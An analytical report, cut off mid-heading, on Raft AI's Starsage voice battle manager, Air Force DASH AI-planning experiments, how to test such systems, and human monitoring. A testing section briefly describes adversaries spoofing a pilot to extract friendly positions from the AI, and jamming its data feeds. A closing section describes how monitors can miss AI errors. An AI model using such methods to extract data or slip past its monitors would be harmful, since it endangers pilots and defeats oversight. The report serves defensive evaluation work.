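Raft also built a program that let Starsage read Link 16 data, and reported that Starsage tracked live aircraft missions with "near-perfect accuracy". The company gave no figure and did not say what it compared the tracks with. Friendly aircraft on Link 16 report their own positions, so following them is much easier than following an enemy who is trying to hide. If the tracked aircraft were all friendly, the result shows that Starsage could read the network correctly, a necessary ability, but is little evidence of how it handles uncertain radar tracks.

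Together, the two demonstrations covered most of the stages between a pilot's request and Starsage's reply. The DASH event tested decisions on simulated data, and Capstone 5 tested radios and a data link under rougher conditions. But all the results come from Raft AI, and neither announcement includes how often a spoken request led to a correct spoken answer.

### What Raft has done since

Raft's publicly announced work in 2026 has centered on other products. Edwards reported in June 2026 that the company had used the Raft Data Platform and the AI Mission System to share data and support joint decisions in an Army demonstration (*Raft Uses Data, AI Platforms in Army NGC2 Lightning Surge 3 Demo*).

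The Space Force then chose Raft to build a prototype planning and battle management system for Kronos, its program to modernize space command and control. Raft (2026) announced the award on 14 July. The Raft Data Platform will combine data from different sources, and the AI Mission System will use several AI agents to plan missions and propose plans for dealing with tasks or threats. The agents will also monitor whether a mission is following its plan and help revise the plan if it is not.

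Some of this resembles what Starsage did in August, when it checked which aircraft had arrived against an air tasking order, a simple form of monitoring a plan. But the Kronos announcement does not mention Starsage or voice radio, so the award is not evidence that the Space Force tested or bought Raft's voice agent. Raft describes the products behind the award as mature and already in operational use, but that description does not cover Starsage.

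The company's standard description of itself has also changed. The spring 2025 releases promoted voice-activated AI, while the Kronos release refers more broadly to data and AI products that connect systems, sensors and operators. The change is weak evidence about Starsage's future, because Kronos is a space planning system and has little use for fighter radio calls.

Raft now belongs to Leonardo DRS, a US defense company that makes sensors and military computers. Leonardo DRS (2026) announced on 28 July that it would buy Raft for $450 million in cash, and on 30 November Targeted News Service carried its announcement that the purchase was complete. According to CPM Defence Network's *Leonardo DRS übernimmt Raft zum Ausbau von Missionssoftware und KI-gestützten Fähigkeiten* (2026), DRS wants to use Raft's software to connect sensor data in new ways and expects the purchase to strengthen its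 position with the Air Force and Space Force. Mishra, whom the article still identifies as Raft's chief executive, said the deal would bring Raft's technology to more customers and more kinds of mission.

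## What Air Force experiments have measured

All of Starsage's published figures come from Raft, but the Air Force has released results from its own experiments with AI for battle management. Most come from the DASH series, in which software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools with advice from battle managers. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle. The tools recommend actions and write plans, and none of the published results measures how well AI talks to a pilot.

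### Splitting the job into decisions

The DASH events follow the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a list of the decisions people make when they command and control forces and the information each decision requires. The model is a method for analyzing that work, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* described it as an AI. Col. Jonathan Zall developed it in 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The model has 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management.

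The three DASH events of 2025 each covered one decision in a sequence. Suppose sensors find an enemy missile launcher. The first decision, "perceive actionable entity", is what the force can and should do about it under the rules of engagement. The second, "match effectors", is which aircraft, ship or other system could best do that. The third, "generate battle courses of action", turns that choice into a plan by adding a route, timing, refueling and other support.

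A team can build a tool for one decision in a couple of weeks, and if the results improve, the Air Force knows which tool to credit. It hopes to use the findings to write requirements for small programs that it can buy and replace separately. The drawback is that each tool starts from a problem free of earlier mistakes. In a real battle, a tool that chose weapons would have to work from the previous decision, including any mistakes in it.

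The Air Force published the most about the 2025 DASH events and much less about those that followed.

| Event | Decision tested | People without AI | With AI | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about a target or other entity | No time published | Seven times faster | Three times as many; no percentage |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system to use | About 10 or 16 minutes, depending on the account | Under 10 seconds | About 70 percent for one tool |
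| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97 percent for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
| Capstone, November 2025 | Targeting and changing plans during a mission | Not published | More than 300 plans; no time | Not published |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three DASH decisions in a row | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one officer's account | Five or six tasks in that time | Not published |
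| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and courses of action | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### DASH 1 and DASH 2

Four companies and a team of military coders built tools for DASH 1, and US and Canadian battle managers used them. The crews first worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that average decision time fell seven-fold (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. It therefore produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem, so much of the increase in valid solutions came from responding to more problems.

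Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the crews used AI only in their second scenario. An assessment team compared the two runs. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, was a partner in the event. Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, did not say who judged whether a solution was valid or what standard applied. Cannon said the software's errors were "on par with human error" but did not give an error rate for the software or for people.

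Six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2. Their tools had to rank the available weapon systems for a given target, and some gave reasons for the ranking. The choices included Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, many of them unfamiliar to Air Force crews. Developers first watched the crews work without AI. They then improved their tools between 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the people who would test them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the 711th collected data on performance, workload and teamwork.

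Published figures for AI's speed in DASH 2 vary widely. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Col. John Ohlund, who by then led the project, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. An airman who participated said the task took about 10 minutes without AI, and the Department of War put the machines' time at under 10 seconds, which would make them at least 60 times faster. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told reporters that AI produced 10 plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That is 120 times faster for the whole set and 400 times faster per plan, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated.

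These figures may describe different things. Ohlund's could be an average across tools or include the time a person took to choose, while Claude's could come from one fast tool. Either way, a crew takes longer to make a decision than a tool takes to produce a list, because somebody still has to read the list.

### What 6,000 solutions are worth

According to Ohlund, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem. A crew that split an hour equally among the problems would have three minutes for each, enough to check only 18 solutions at 10 seconds apiece.

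Ohlund also said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 percent. He did not say whether this company was one of the two with 6,000 solutions. The following table applies these percentages to a hypothetical tool that produced exactly 6,000.

| | 70 percent valid | 90 percent valid |
|---|---|---|
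| Valid solutions | 4,200 | 5,400 |
| Invalid solutions | 1,800 | 600 |
| Invalid solutions per problem | 90 | 30 |
| Problems out of 20 with an invalid first choice, if the ranking is no better than chance | 6 | 2 |

The last row matters most to a busy crew, which will look mainly at the top of the list. If the ranking put a valid solution first every time, the 1,800 bad ones would do little harm. But a ranking could also do worse than chance, since a tool that ignores some drawback of a weapon may rank that weapon first because of the omission. The Air Force did not publish how often the first choice was valid.

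If one change would have cut the invalid share of recommendations from about 30 percent to under 10, a single fault caused roughly two-thirds or more of the bad ones. A single fault is easier for a programmer to fix, but it is dangerous for a crew that counts on a long list to include a valid option. If five options each had an independent 30 percent chance of being invalid, all five would be invalid only about once in 400 problems. With a shared fault, all five could be invalid whenever a problem triggered it, and the crew would get no warning because the options would agree with each other.

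A large number of solutions can also include very little variety. Two identical bombers, five routes and ten departure times give 100 solutions that are all versions of one idea. One unfamiliar option can be more useful than all 100. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance plane when he needed to investigate something, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

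The figure of more than 90 percent was a prediction, and Ohlund did not report a run with the corrected software. He described the error rates in DASH 2 as similar to those of people but gave no human percentage. The human figure later measured in DASH 3, on a harder task, was only 48 percent, so matching human crews on such problems may not be a high standard.

### The warning about unusable plans, and the reply

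The Air Force published its favorable account of DASH 2 on Nellis Air Force Base's website on 19 September 2025. Days later, at a conference near Washington, Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported his example, a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Clouds can hide a target's heat from the weapon's sensor.

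Claude was describing an omission, though The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* treated such mistakes as hallucinations. The weapon and the target both exist, and every statement in the plan may be true, so a program that compares the text with the data, as one might for a picture call, would find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, someone has to know that the weather matters and notice that the plan ignores it.

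Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left developers no time to build in all the "checks and balances". He expected later versions to account for such factors but still wanted a person to confirm that each plan would work. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle management programs, said at the same conference that he wanted to keep the uses of AI narrow enough that people have a good sense of what a correct answer should look like. That safeguard is difficult to apply to problems so broad that the crews lack training in half of the options.

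DASH 3, which was already under way when Claude gave his warning, provided the strongest evidence against it. Six companies and a military team built tools to produce full courses of action, and US, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem, including planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 percent. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations.

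In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the best company's developers had differed from the others by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something the software could use. Both the people and the tools had received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including statistics on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, but the software did not.

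This supports Claude's view that the errors came partly from hurried construction. A carefully prepared tool can produce mostly usable plans for this sort of problem much faster than people can. It is less clear that the weakness he described is gone, because the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather. Organizers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool can respond correctly to a closed airfield and still send an infrared-guided weapon into cloud.

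The comparison with people also favored the software. The 97 percent is the result for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent is typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish an average for the tools or a score for the best human crew. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they normally use.

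The software had not seen the scenario before either, but its developers had prepared the data for it. In a real battle, new information arrives in awkward formats during the fight, and a company's engineers may not be there to reformat it. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but in need of work. That fits Ohlund's assessment that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps.

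The Air Force scored the plans, again with the 711th as a partner. Neither account gives the judges' names, the number of plans they scored or whether they knew which plans came from software. The 49-point gap is too large to dismiss because of these omissions alone, but judges who knew the source could have scored one side more generously, and whether a plan is "viable" is partly a matter of judgment.

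### The November 2025 Capstone

The Air Force's twice-yearly Capstone experiments test tools that are closer to use than the future ideas explored at DASH events. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* describes one held on 17–21 November 2025. Personnel from all four of the older US services and from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used Palantir software to choose targets and to change plans when, for instance, an air base closed or weapons ran short.

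The crews faced the same scenario, targets and air tasking orders every day, but organizers made conditions harder over the five days. Henley reports in *Capstone 2025* that the crews generated more than 300 solutions and tracked more than 500 aircraft and other assets. Early in the week they noticed discrepancies in the targeting recommendations from Maverick, a Palantir tool. They changed the priorities they had given it, and its recommendations became more accurate.

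This is a useful example of people catching and correcting a tool's mistakes, but it does not establish how accurate the tool became. By the end of the week, the crews had practiced and tuned Maverick on the same set of targets. The improvement is more impressive because the difficulty rose, but the same settings might work poorly on a different set. The Air Force published no error rate, planning time or comparison with crews who had no AI, so the 300 solutions have the same limitation as the 6,000 in DASH 2.

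### Linking the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in one experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, a second matched weapons and other systems to each suggestion, and a third built the plans. In each simulation, the three tools came from different teams. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied a program called an orchestrator to pass data between the tools, and the crews saw the same screen layout whichever tools were running.

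Linking the tools allows errors to pass from one decision to the next, which the earlier events could not test. If each of the three tools were right 90 percent of the time, and one wrong answer anywhere spoiled the plan, about 73 percent of plans would be sound. The figure could be higher if the crew corrected mistakes between steps, or if a later tool rejected a bad suggestion. The Air Force could have measured this at MASH, but it has published no error rate for the sequence or for any of the tools.

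In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends on speed resembled the previous results. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, gave the only specific comparison. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and with the tools it completed five or six in that time. That is roughly eight to 12 minutes per task, far longer than the seconds that officials quoted for the software in DASH 2. Sochia's comparison may be a better guide to the time a crew would save, because people had to use the output, but it is one officer's estimate after a week of practice.

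The Air Force and Space Force crews at MASH also evaluated the software, and Henley called them expert evaluators in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. They looked for flaws in its reasoning and reported them to the developers sitting behind them. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's work on the event, saw a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week. Such close contact is a good way to improve a tool but a weaker way to evaluate it, because the evaluators have helped shape the tool and learned how to get good answers from it.

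The next DASH took place in July 2026. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* lists its tasks as recommending actions against targets and quickly generating courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulated battle. Such changes are demanding for software because a plan can become forbidden after a tool writes it but before someone approves it.

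Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the laboratory also brought software that assessed each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools. Automatic measurement should make times more reliable than a participant's memory. The laboratory described the results as measures of how the process ran, so they could show that a crew finished sooner but not that its plan would work. The 711th analyzed the human side, and Frost said that a well-designed combination of people and software can free up a battle manager's attention. The September 2026 report of the event gave no figures for speed, accuracy or workload.

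### Starsage's part, and what carries over to the radio

Raft has publicly linked Starsage to one DASH event, the first. In its announcement, Raft names the Las Vegas center that hosted DASH 1 and lists "BattleEffects", the Air Force's term for valid solutions there, among its software's outputs. The Air Force reported results for the event as a whole, so the seven-fold gain in speed does not measure Starsage's own performance. Raft's figure of 99 percent does not appear in the Air Force's account. Raft (2025) also announced that it had delivered a Starsage prototype at an earlier Capstone, 24B.

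It is not known whether Starsage took part in later events. The Air Force asked reporters not to name the companies in DASH 2, did not identify those in DASH 3, and named none in its reports of the 2026 events. Published accounts of the November 2025 Capstone mention Palantir's tools but not Raft. Raft says it developed Starsage under the Transformational Model, which is also the foundation of the DASH tools.

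The DASH results are the best public support for Mishra's claim that AI can turn minutes into seconds, but only for planning. A crew can take 10 or 20 minutes to choose weapons, refueling and routes, so software can save a lot of time there. It can save much less on a simple picture call, and none of these experiments measured how long pilots wait for a busy controller.

The DASH tools took in digital tasks and documents and showed their answers on a screen to battle managers, who could compare options, ask for reasons and reject a bad plan before it reached anyone in the air. Starsage, by contrast, has to interpret speech over a noisy radio and reply with one short answer. The pilot cannot scroll through 300 alternatives and may be unable to see the data behind that answer. A mistake that a battle manager would have caught in DASH could therefore reach the pilot directly.

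The results apply better to some requests than to others. If a pilot low on fuel asks for a replacement, software has to find an aircraft with the right weapons, enough fuel and enough time to arrive, which is close to the matching task in DASH 2. The software could also make the same kind of mistake, by sending an aircraft whose weapons won't work in the weather over the target. The main risks in a picture call are a stale track, a wrong count or a misheard question, and a tool could score 97 percent in DASH 3 without being tested on any of them.

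## How to test an AI battle manager

A trial to decide whether pilots should rely on an AI battle manager needs to be one the system could fail. The US military uses developmental tests to help engineers find and fix faults, and operational tests to learn whether ordinary crews can do their jobs with a product in realistic conditions. Operational tests are therefore the main way to judge whether a system is ready.

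The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules for operational tests of military AI. It concentrates on software that learned from examples with known answers, such as recordings paired with correct transcripts. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until methods for testing it mature. Speech recognition like Starsage's would probably fall under the manual, but a language model that wrote picture calls would not. Raft has not explained which parts of Starsage use language models, but most of the manual's methods would suit the whole system.

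### Listing the calls and ranking the errors

Testers should begin by listing the calls the system may make. The list might include picture calls, threat warnings and announcements about the minimum force package, but leave out orders to commit. Each entry should define a correct answer and state when the software should report that it has no current data or call a human battle manager. Without these criteria, testers would have to decide on the spot whether an odd reply was good enough.

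A system can also fail by performing unintended tasks, and under the manual, testers measure how often this happens. For Starsage, that could mean saying "Viper commit" when it has authority only to describe the picture.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate the consequences of errors, but it does not rank those consequences for battle management. The limits in this table are illustrative. In a real trial, pilots, battle managers and commanders would need to set them.

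| Error | Possible result | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a friendly aircraft "hostile" | A pilot fires at it | 1 in 10,000 |
| Leaving a second enemy group out of a picture call | Pilots attack without allowing for it | 1 in 1,000 |
| Giving a threat's bearing from the wrong aircraft | A pilot turns the wrong way | 1 in 1,000 |
| Announcing the minimum force when an essential aircraft is missing | The mission starts without it | 1 in 1,000 |
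| Counting one enemy aircraft twice | Pilots prepare for a larger group | 1 in 100 |
| Mishearing a routine request and asking for a repeat | The pilot loses a few seconds | 1 in 20 |

A single accuracy score would not show these differences. The manual calls for at least two other measures: recall, the share of real enemy groups that the software identifies, and precision, the share of its "hostile" labels that are correct. Suppose a scenario has 20 enemy groups and five friendly ones, and the software calls all 25 hostile. Its recall is 100 percent and its precision is 80 percent, but it has put five friendly groups at risk. Raft's 99 percent figure is closer to recall.

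### Comparing the software with people

The trial also needs a human baseline, because an error rate of 1 percent could be better or worse than what pilots get now. Battle managers with ordinary experience should face the same scenarios as the software, with the same feeds and their normal equipment. Half the crews should work with the software first and half with the human battle managers first, so that practice doesn't favor either. Judges should grade written transcripts without knowing which came from a person.

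The trial should also vary the number of pilots per battle manager to test Mishra's argument for one agent per pilot. It should time the replies of human battle managers with perhaps two, four and eight pilots calling them. Sharply slower replies at eight would support her argument. If replies barely slow down, an agent for each pilot would save little time.

Mishra told Fox News that Starsage turned minutes into seconds. If so, the time saved could determine whether a pilot gets an answer soon enough to use it. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 600 knots each, and neither turns or changes speed. They close at 1,200 knots, which is 20 nautical miles a minute, or about 0.67 nautical miles in two seconds. If the enemy is 35 nautical miles away when the pilot asks for help, the aircraft will meet in 105 seconds. An answer that takes two minutes would arrive 15 seconds too late.

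If a human takes 10 seconds, however, the aircraft close by only 3.3 nautical miles. Software that answers in two seconds saves about 2.7 nautical miles, a useful but much smaller gain. Speaking time also limits the gain. The aircraft close by two nautical miles during a six-second picture call, whether a person or a machine says it.

No published measurement shows that battle managers take minutes to give a picture call. The figure of about 10 minutes from DASH 2 is for matching weapons to targets. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers there, told DefenseScoop that a hard matching task may require two weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link.

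Testers should time each exchange from the end of the pilot's request to the end of a correct reply, including any wait for a busy controller or a clear frequency and any time the pilot spends asking again. A fast wrong answer would count against the system. At a closing speed of 1,200 knots, a pilot who follows a wrong bearing for 30 seconds before noticing loses 10 nautical miles, several times the distance the quick reply saved.

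### From simulated feeds to live radios

Under the Department of Defense manual, testers may not judge a system's operational performance on its training data. They must also withhold a separate set of test data from the developers, including unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs. For Starsage, this set could contain new voices, unusual formations and a flight missing from the air tasking order. Withholding the data would also prevent a company from cleaning it beforehand, as the most successful team in DASH 3 did.

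The software should stay the same throughout the trial, but Raft says Starsage changed during its DASH event. The manual requires test plans to state when and how often a model trains, including during the test.

Testers can then add realism in stages. With recorded requests and saved sensor data, they can run thousands of cheap trials with known answers. Next, they can use pilots in simulators, who interrupt, change their minds and forget the standard phrases. Flying real jets against simulated enemies adds engine noise, oxygen masks and live radios. When other jets play the enemy, the software must also handle gaps and delays in real radar data. If accuracy drops from one stage to the next, the likely cause is whatever the testers just added.

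On the first flights with live radar, Starsage could send its answers to a log while a human controller talked to the pilots. Testers could compare both sets of answers with the jets' recorded positions before letting pilots rely on the software. They would still need simulation for events too rare or dangerous to stage, and the manual requires them to check how closely it matches real conditions.

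An enemy would also try to make the system fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* recounts that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Jamming drowns out a signal, spoofing imitates one, and a decoy looks like a real target to a sensor. A trial could cover part of a call sign with static, add false aircraft to the radar feed and cut Link 16 for 30 seconds. After losing the link, the software should alert the pilot that its data is old. If it gives a picture call from half-minute-old positions without that warning, testers should count the call as an error even if it is right.

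Other attacks exploit the AI itself. The manual's list includes "interrogation", which means querying a system to extract information. Someone who broke into the radio network could imitate a pilot and ask Starsage where the nearest friendly aircraft is. Testers should try this, and should also attack the computers that run the software. The Pentagon has a newer manual for engineering tests of cyber defenses (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

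### How many correct calls are enough

Even 99 percent accuracy may be too low for a system that speaks often. If it makes 50 calls in a mission, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. About four missions in ten would include at least one wrong call. To have a 95 percent chance of getting all 50 right, the system could make only about one error per 1,000 calls.

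Showing that a system is this reliable takes a large trial. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct calls in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* is approximately 3/*n* when *p* is small.

After 100 correct calls and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 percent. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the system needs about 3,000 correct calls in a row, or 60 missions of 50 calls each. If it makes one error, the requirement rises to about 4,740 calls. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the test calls resemble those the system will handle in service.

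The stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 for calling a friendly aircraft "hostile" would require about 30,000 calls without that error. Only calls about friendly aircraft would count, because the software can't make that mistake about an enemy. Live flights could hardly supply that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation. Testers could also bar the software from calling any aircraft "hostile" and leave that call to a human.

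Raft's 99 percent success rate is hard to use without the number of trials. If Starsage succeeded 99 times out of 100, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 4.7 percent. With 990 successes out of 1,000, the limit would be about 1.7 percent.

Before the trial starts, testers should set the pass mark, including the number of calls, the limit for each kind of error and any separate limits for jammed conditions. If testers can stop whenever they like, they may stop after a lucky run, and the 3/*n* rule will no longer hold. If a developer fixes a fault midway, the count should start again, because the repair may have introduced another fault.

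### When one fault causes many errors

Real errors often share a cause, so they can't be assumed to be independent. Suppose one mission in 100 includes a type of jamming that makes all 50 of the system's calls wrong, and the system makes no other errors. It still gets 99 percent of its calls right, and 99 percent of missions have no errors, compared with 60 percent in the earlier example. But in the remaining 1 percent of missions, pilots get no correct information from it. A trial that left out that type of jamming could record 3,000 correct calls in a row and miss the fault.

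Repeating a scenario creates a similar problem. If testers run 60 scenarios 50 times each, they will have 3,000 calls. But if the software behaves the same way in every repeat, the trial will contain only 60 independent results, and the upper limit on the error rate will be about 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The repeated scenario at the 2025 Capstone helped organizers track changes in the tools' performance, as Henley reported, but an acceptance trial needs much more variety.

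Giving each pilot a separate agent can spread one fault across a whole formation. Suppose four pilots each have an agent with a 1 percent chance of answering a particular question wrongly. If the errors were independent, all four agents would be wrong together once in 100 million times. If the agents run the same software on the same feed, and a stale track causes the error, all four could be wrong together once in 100 times. A pilot who checked with another pilot would then hear the same wrong answer and might trust it more.

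Two human controllers can share a bad radar picture, but they are less likely than two Starsage agents to misread it in the same way. The trial should therefore run as many agents at once as a real mission would. Testers could put a known fault into the feed and count how many pilots receive the wrong answer. The Department of Defense manual also suggests differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Two copies of Starsage would be a poor choice for this test because they would probably agree even when both were wrong.

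### Who checks the tests

Since early 2025 the Pentagon has published more guidance on testing AI and sharply cut the office that oversees operational tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February. In September the Department of Defense (2025) completed a companion guidebook for autonomous systems. Both cover developmental testing, so they are more useful for finding faults in a battle manager than for deciding whether it is ready for combat.

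Congress created the oversight office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of good systems to the troops. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the oversight office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Air warfare positions fell from 14 to four, then rose to six. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

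The individual services still run their own tests, so the Air Force could give an AI battle manager a demanding trial without a larger Pentagon oversight office. Former officials made a similar point in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), suggesting that the office's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not. Auditors were more worried, warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which opposes the cuts. The auditors also found that some remaining staff had to oversee programs in fields they did not know well.

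That loss of expertise would matter for a voice system because a reviewer who didn't know the radio codes might mistake a wrongly used "hostile" for just a poor choice of words. The office may also not review some fast prototyping programs at all. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast prototyping route were on the oversight list in February 2026. It is not publicly known whether Starsage is on the list.

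The Department of Defense has separate rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), but software that only talks to pilots probably falls outside them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a wider definition that includes software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. A battle manager that assigned targets might count as a weapon system under that definition, but one that gave only picture calls probably would not.

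The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and standard methods for testing national security AI within 120. Those deadlines fell in early September and early October, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met them. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

Congress set later deadlines in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a new team that must write a framework for assessing AI across the Defense Department, including test procedures and performance standards. The framework is due by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The team must then assess major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section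 1533* (2025).

Hegseth wants the military to adopt AI at wartime speed. His January 2026 memo includes a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, according to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. If this means replacing a model soon after a better one appears, long trials will be hard to fit in. A battle manager that had passed 3,000 calls would need testing again after each replacement. Testers could automate the simulated part and rerun it quickly, but flights with real radios and radar would still take time.

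### Why early demonstrations are still useful

An early demonstration can be worthwhile even if it includes only a few calls. Many of the faults that stop a new system from working are in its connections to other equipment, and a few attempts can expose them. Raft's engineers found the faulty audio filter at Capstone 5 because they connected Starsage to a real communications server, and they would not have found it in thousands of simulated calls that bypassed the server.

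DASH 2 revealed similar problems within two weeks. Mohan told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes failed to recognize a particular message, which suggested that the Air Force should organize its data better. Companies also struggled to combine information from different sources. One team said it could have built a better tool if the government had released sample data when it first asked for proposals. A short experiment is a cheap way to find such problems before anyone pays for 60 missions.

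Early events help the Air Force write requirements and see which tools are worth developing. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that runs the experiments, told Henley that the more promising tools move on to larger exercises. These events were never meant as acceptance tests, so it would be unfair to criticize the August 2025 test for lacking 3,000 calls and wrong to treat it as proof that Starsage is ready.

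Publishing the number of calls and errors from a demonstration would take little effort and make the demonstration much more informative. Even 100 calls with two errors would give testers a rough failure rate and two faults to investigate. They could then decide whether the system was ready for a full trial.

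## Who supervises the system and who answers for its mistakes

Testing can reduce an AI battle manager's errors but not eliminate them, so someone has to catch the rest during the mission. In the August 2025 test, a human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could tell Starsage to call a person. Fox News did not report how many pilots the human manager watched or what that manager could see and hear.

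Letting pilots ask for a human is a weak safeguard on its own, because the pilot must first suspect a mistake and a wrong picture call sounds the same as a correct one. As Fox News described it, the request also went through Starsage, so a speech recognition fault could keep the pilot from reaching the human. A separate radio frequency would avoid that problem, but the human monitor would still have to catch most errors.

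### What a monitor must do

To stop a wrong call from causing harm, a monitor must hear it, check it against an independent picture of the airspace, notice the error and correct it before the pilot acts.

The picture has to be independent because a screen that used Starsage's merged list of tracks would show the same duplicated jet. The monitor needs the separate radar and Link 16 feeds and enough time to study them before the call comes.

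Even an alert monitor will find it hard to correct a mistaken call before the pilot acts on it. If the monitor needs three seconds after the call to recognize the error, one to key the radio and three to give the correction, two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots will cover about 2.3 nautical miles in that time. The delay is probably tolerable if the call gave the wrong number of aircraft, but if it wrongly labeled an aircraft "hostile", the pilot may already have fired.

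The workload grows quickly if every pilot has an agent. Eight agents that each speak every 30 seconds produce a call every 3.75 seconds, or 960 an hour. The figures in the table are for evenly spaced calls that each take six seconds to say, like the invented picture call.

| Agents | Seconds between the starts of calls | Seconds of speech in every 30 | Seconds left to check each call |
|---|---|---|---|
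| 1 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 48 | None |

With eight agents, the calls overlap, and one person can't listen to them all. Transcripts would help only a little, because someone reading four words a second needs 4.5 seconds for an 18-word call, which is longer than the gap between calls. Real calls would also bunch together when a fight began, just when a mistake could do the most harm.

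The designers could reduce this load by having all the agents use one shared list of tracks, so the monitor could check the list instead of every call. Checking the list would catch a duplicated jet but not a misheard call sign. The designers could also have a second program compare each call with the data and alert the monitor to differences, though the monitor would then depend on that program.

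A third approach is to hold back the most dangerous calls, such as "hostile" or an order to commit, until the monitor approves them. Pilots would wait a few seconds longer for those calls and get routine information immediately. This is the only one of the three designs in which the monitor always acts before the pilot hears one of these calls.

### How often people accept a machine's mistake

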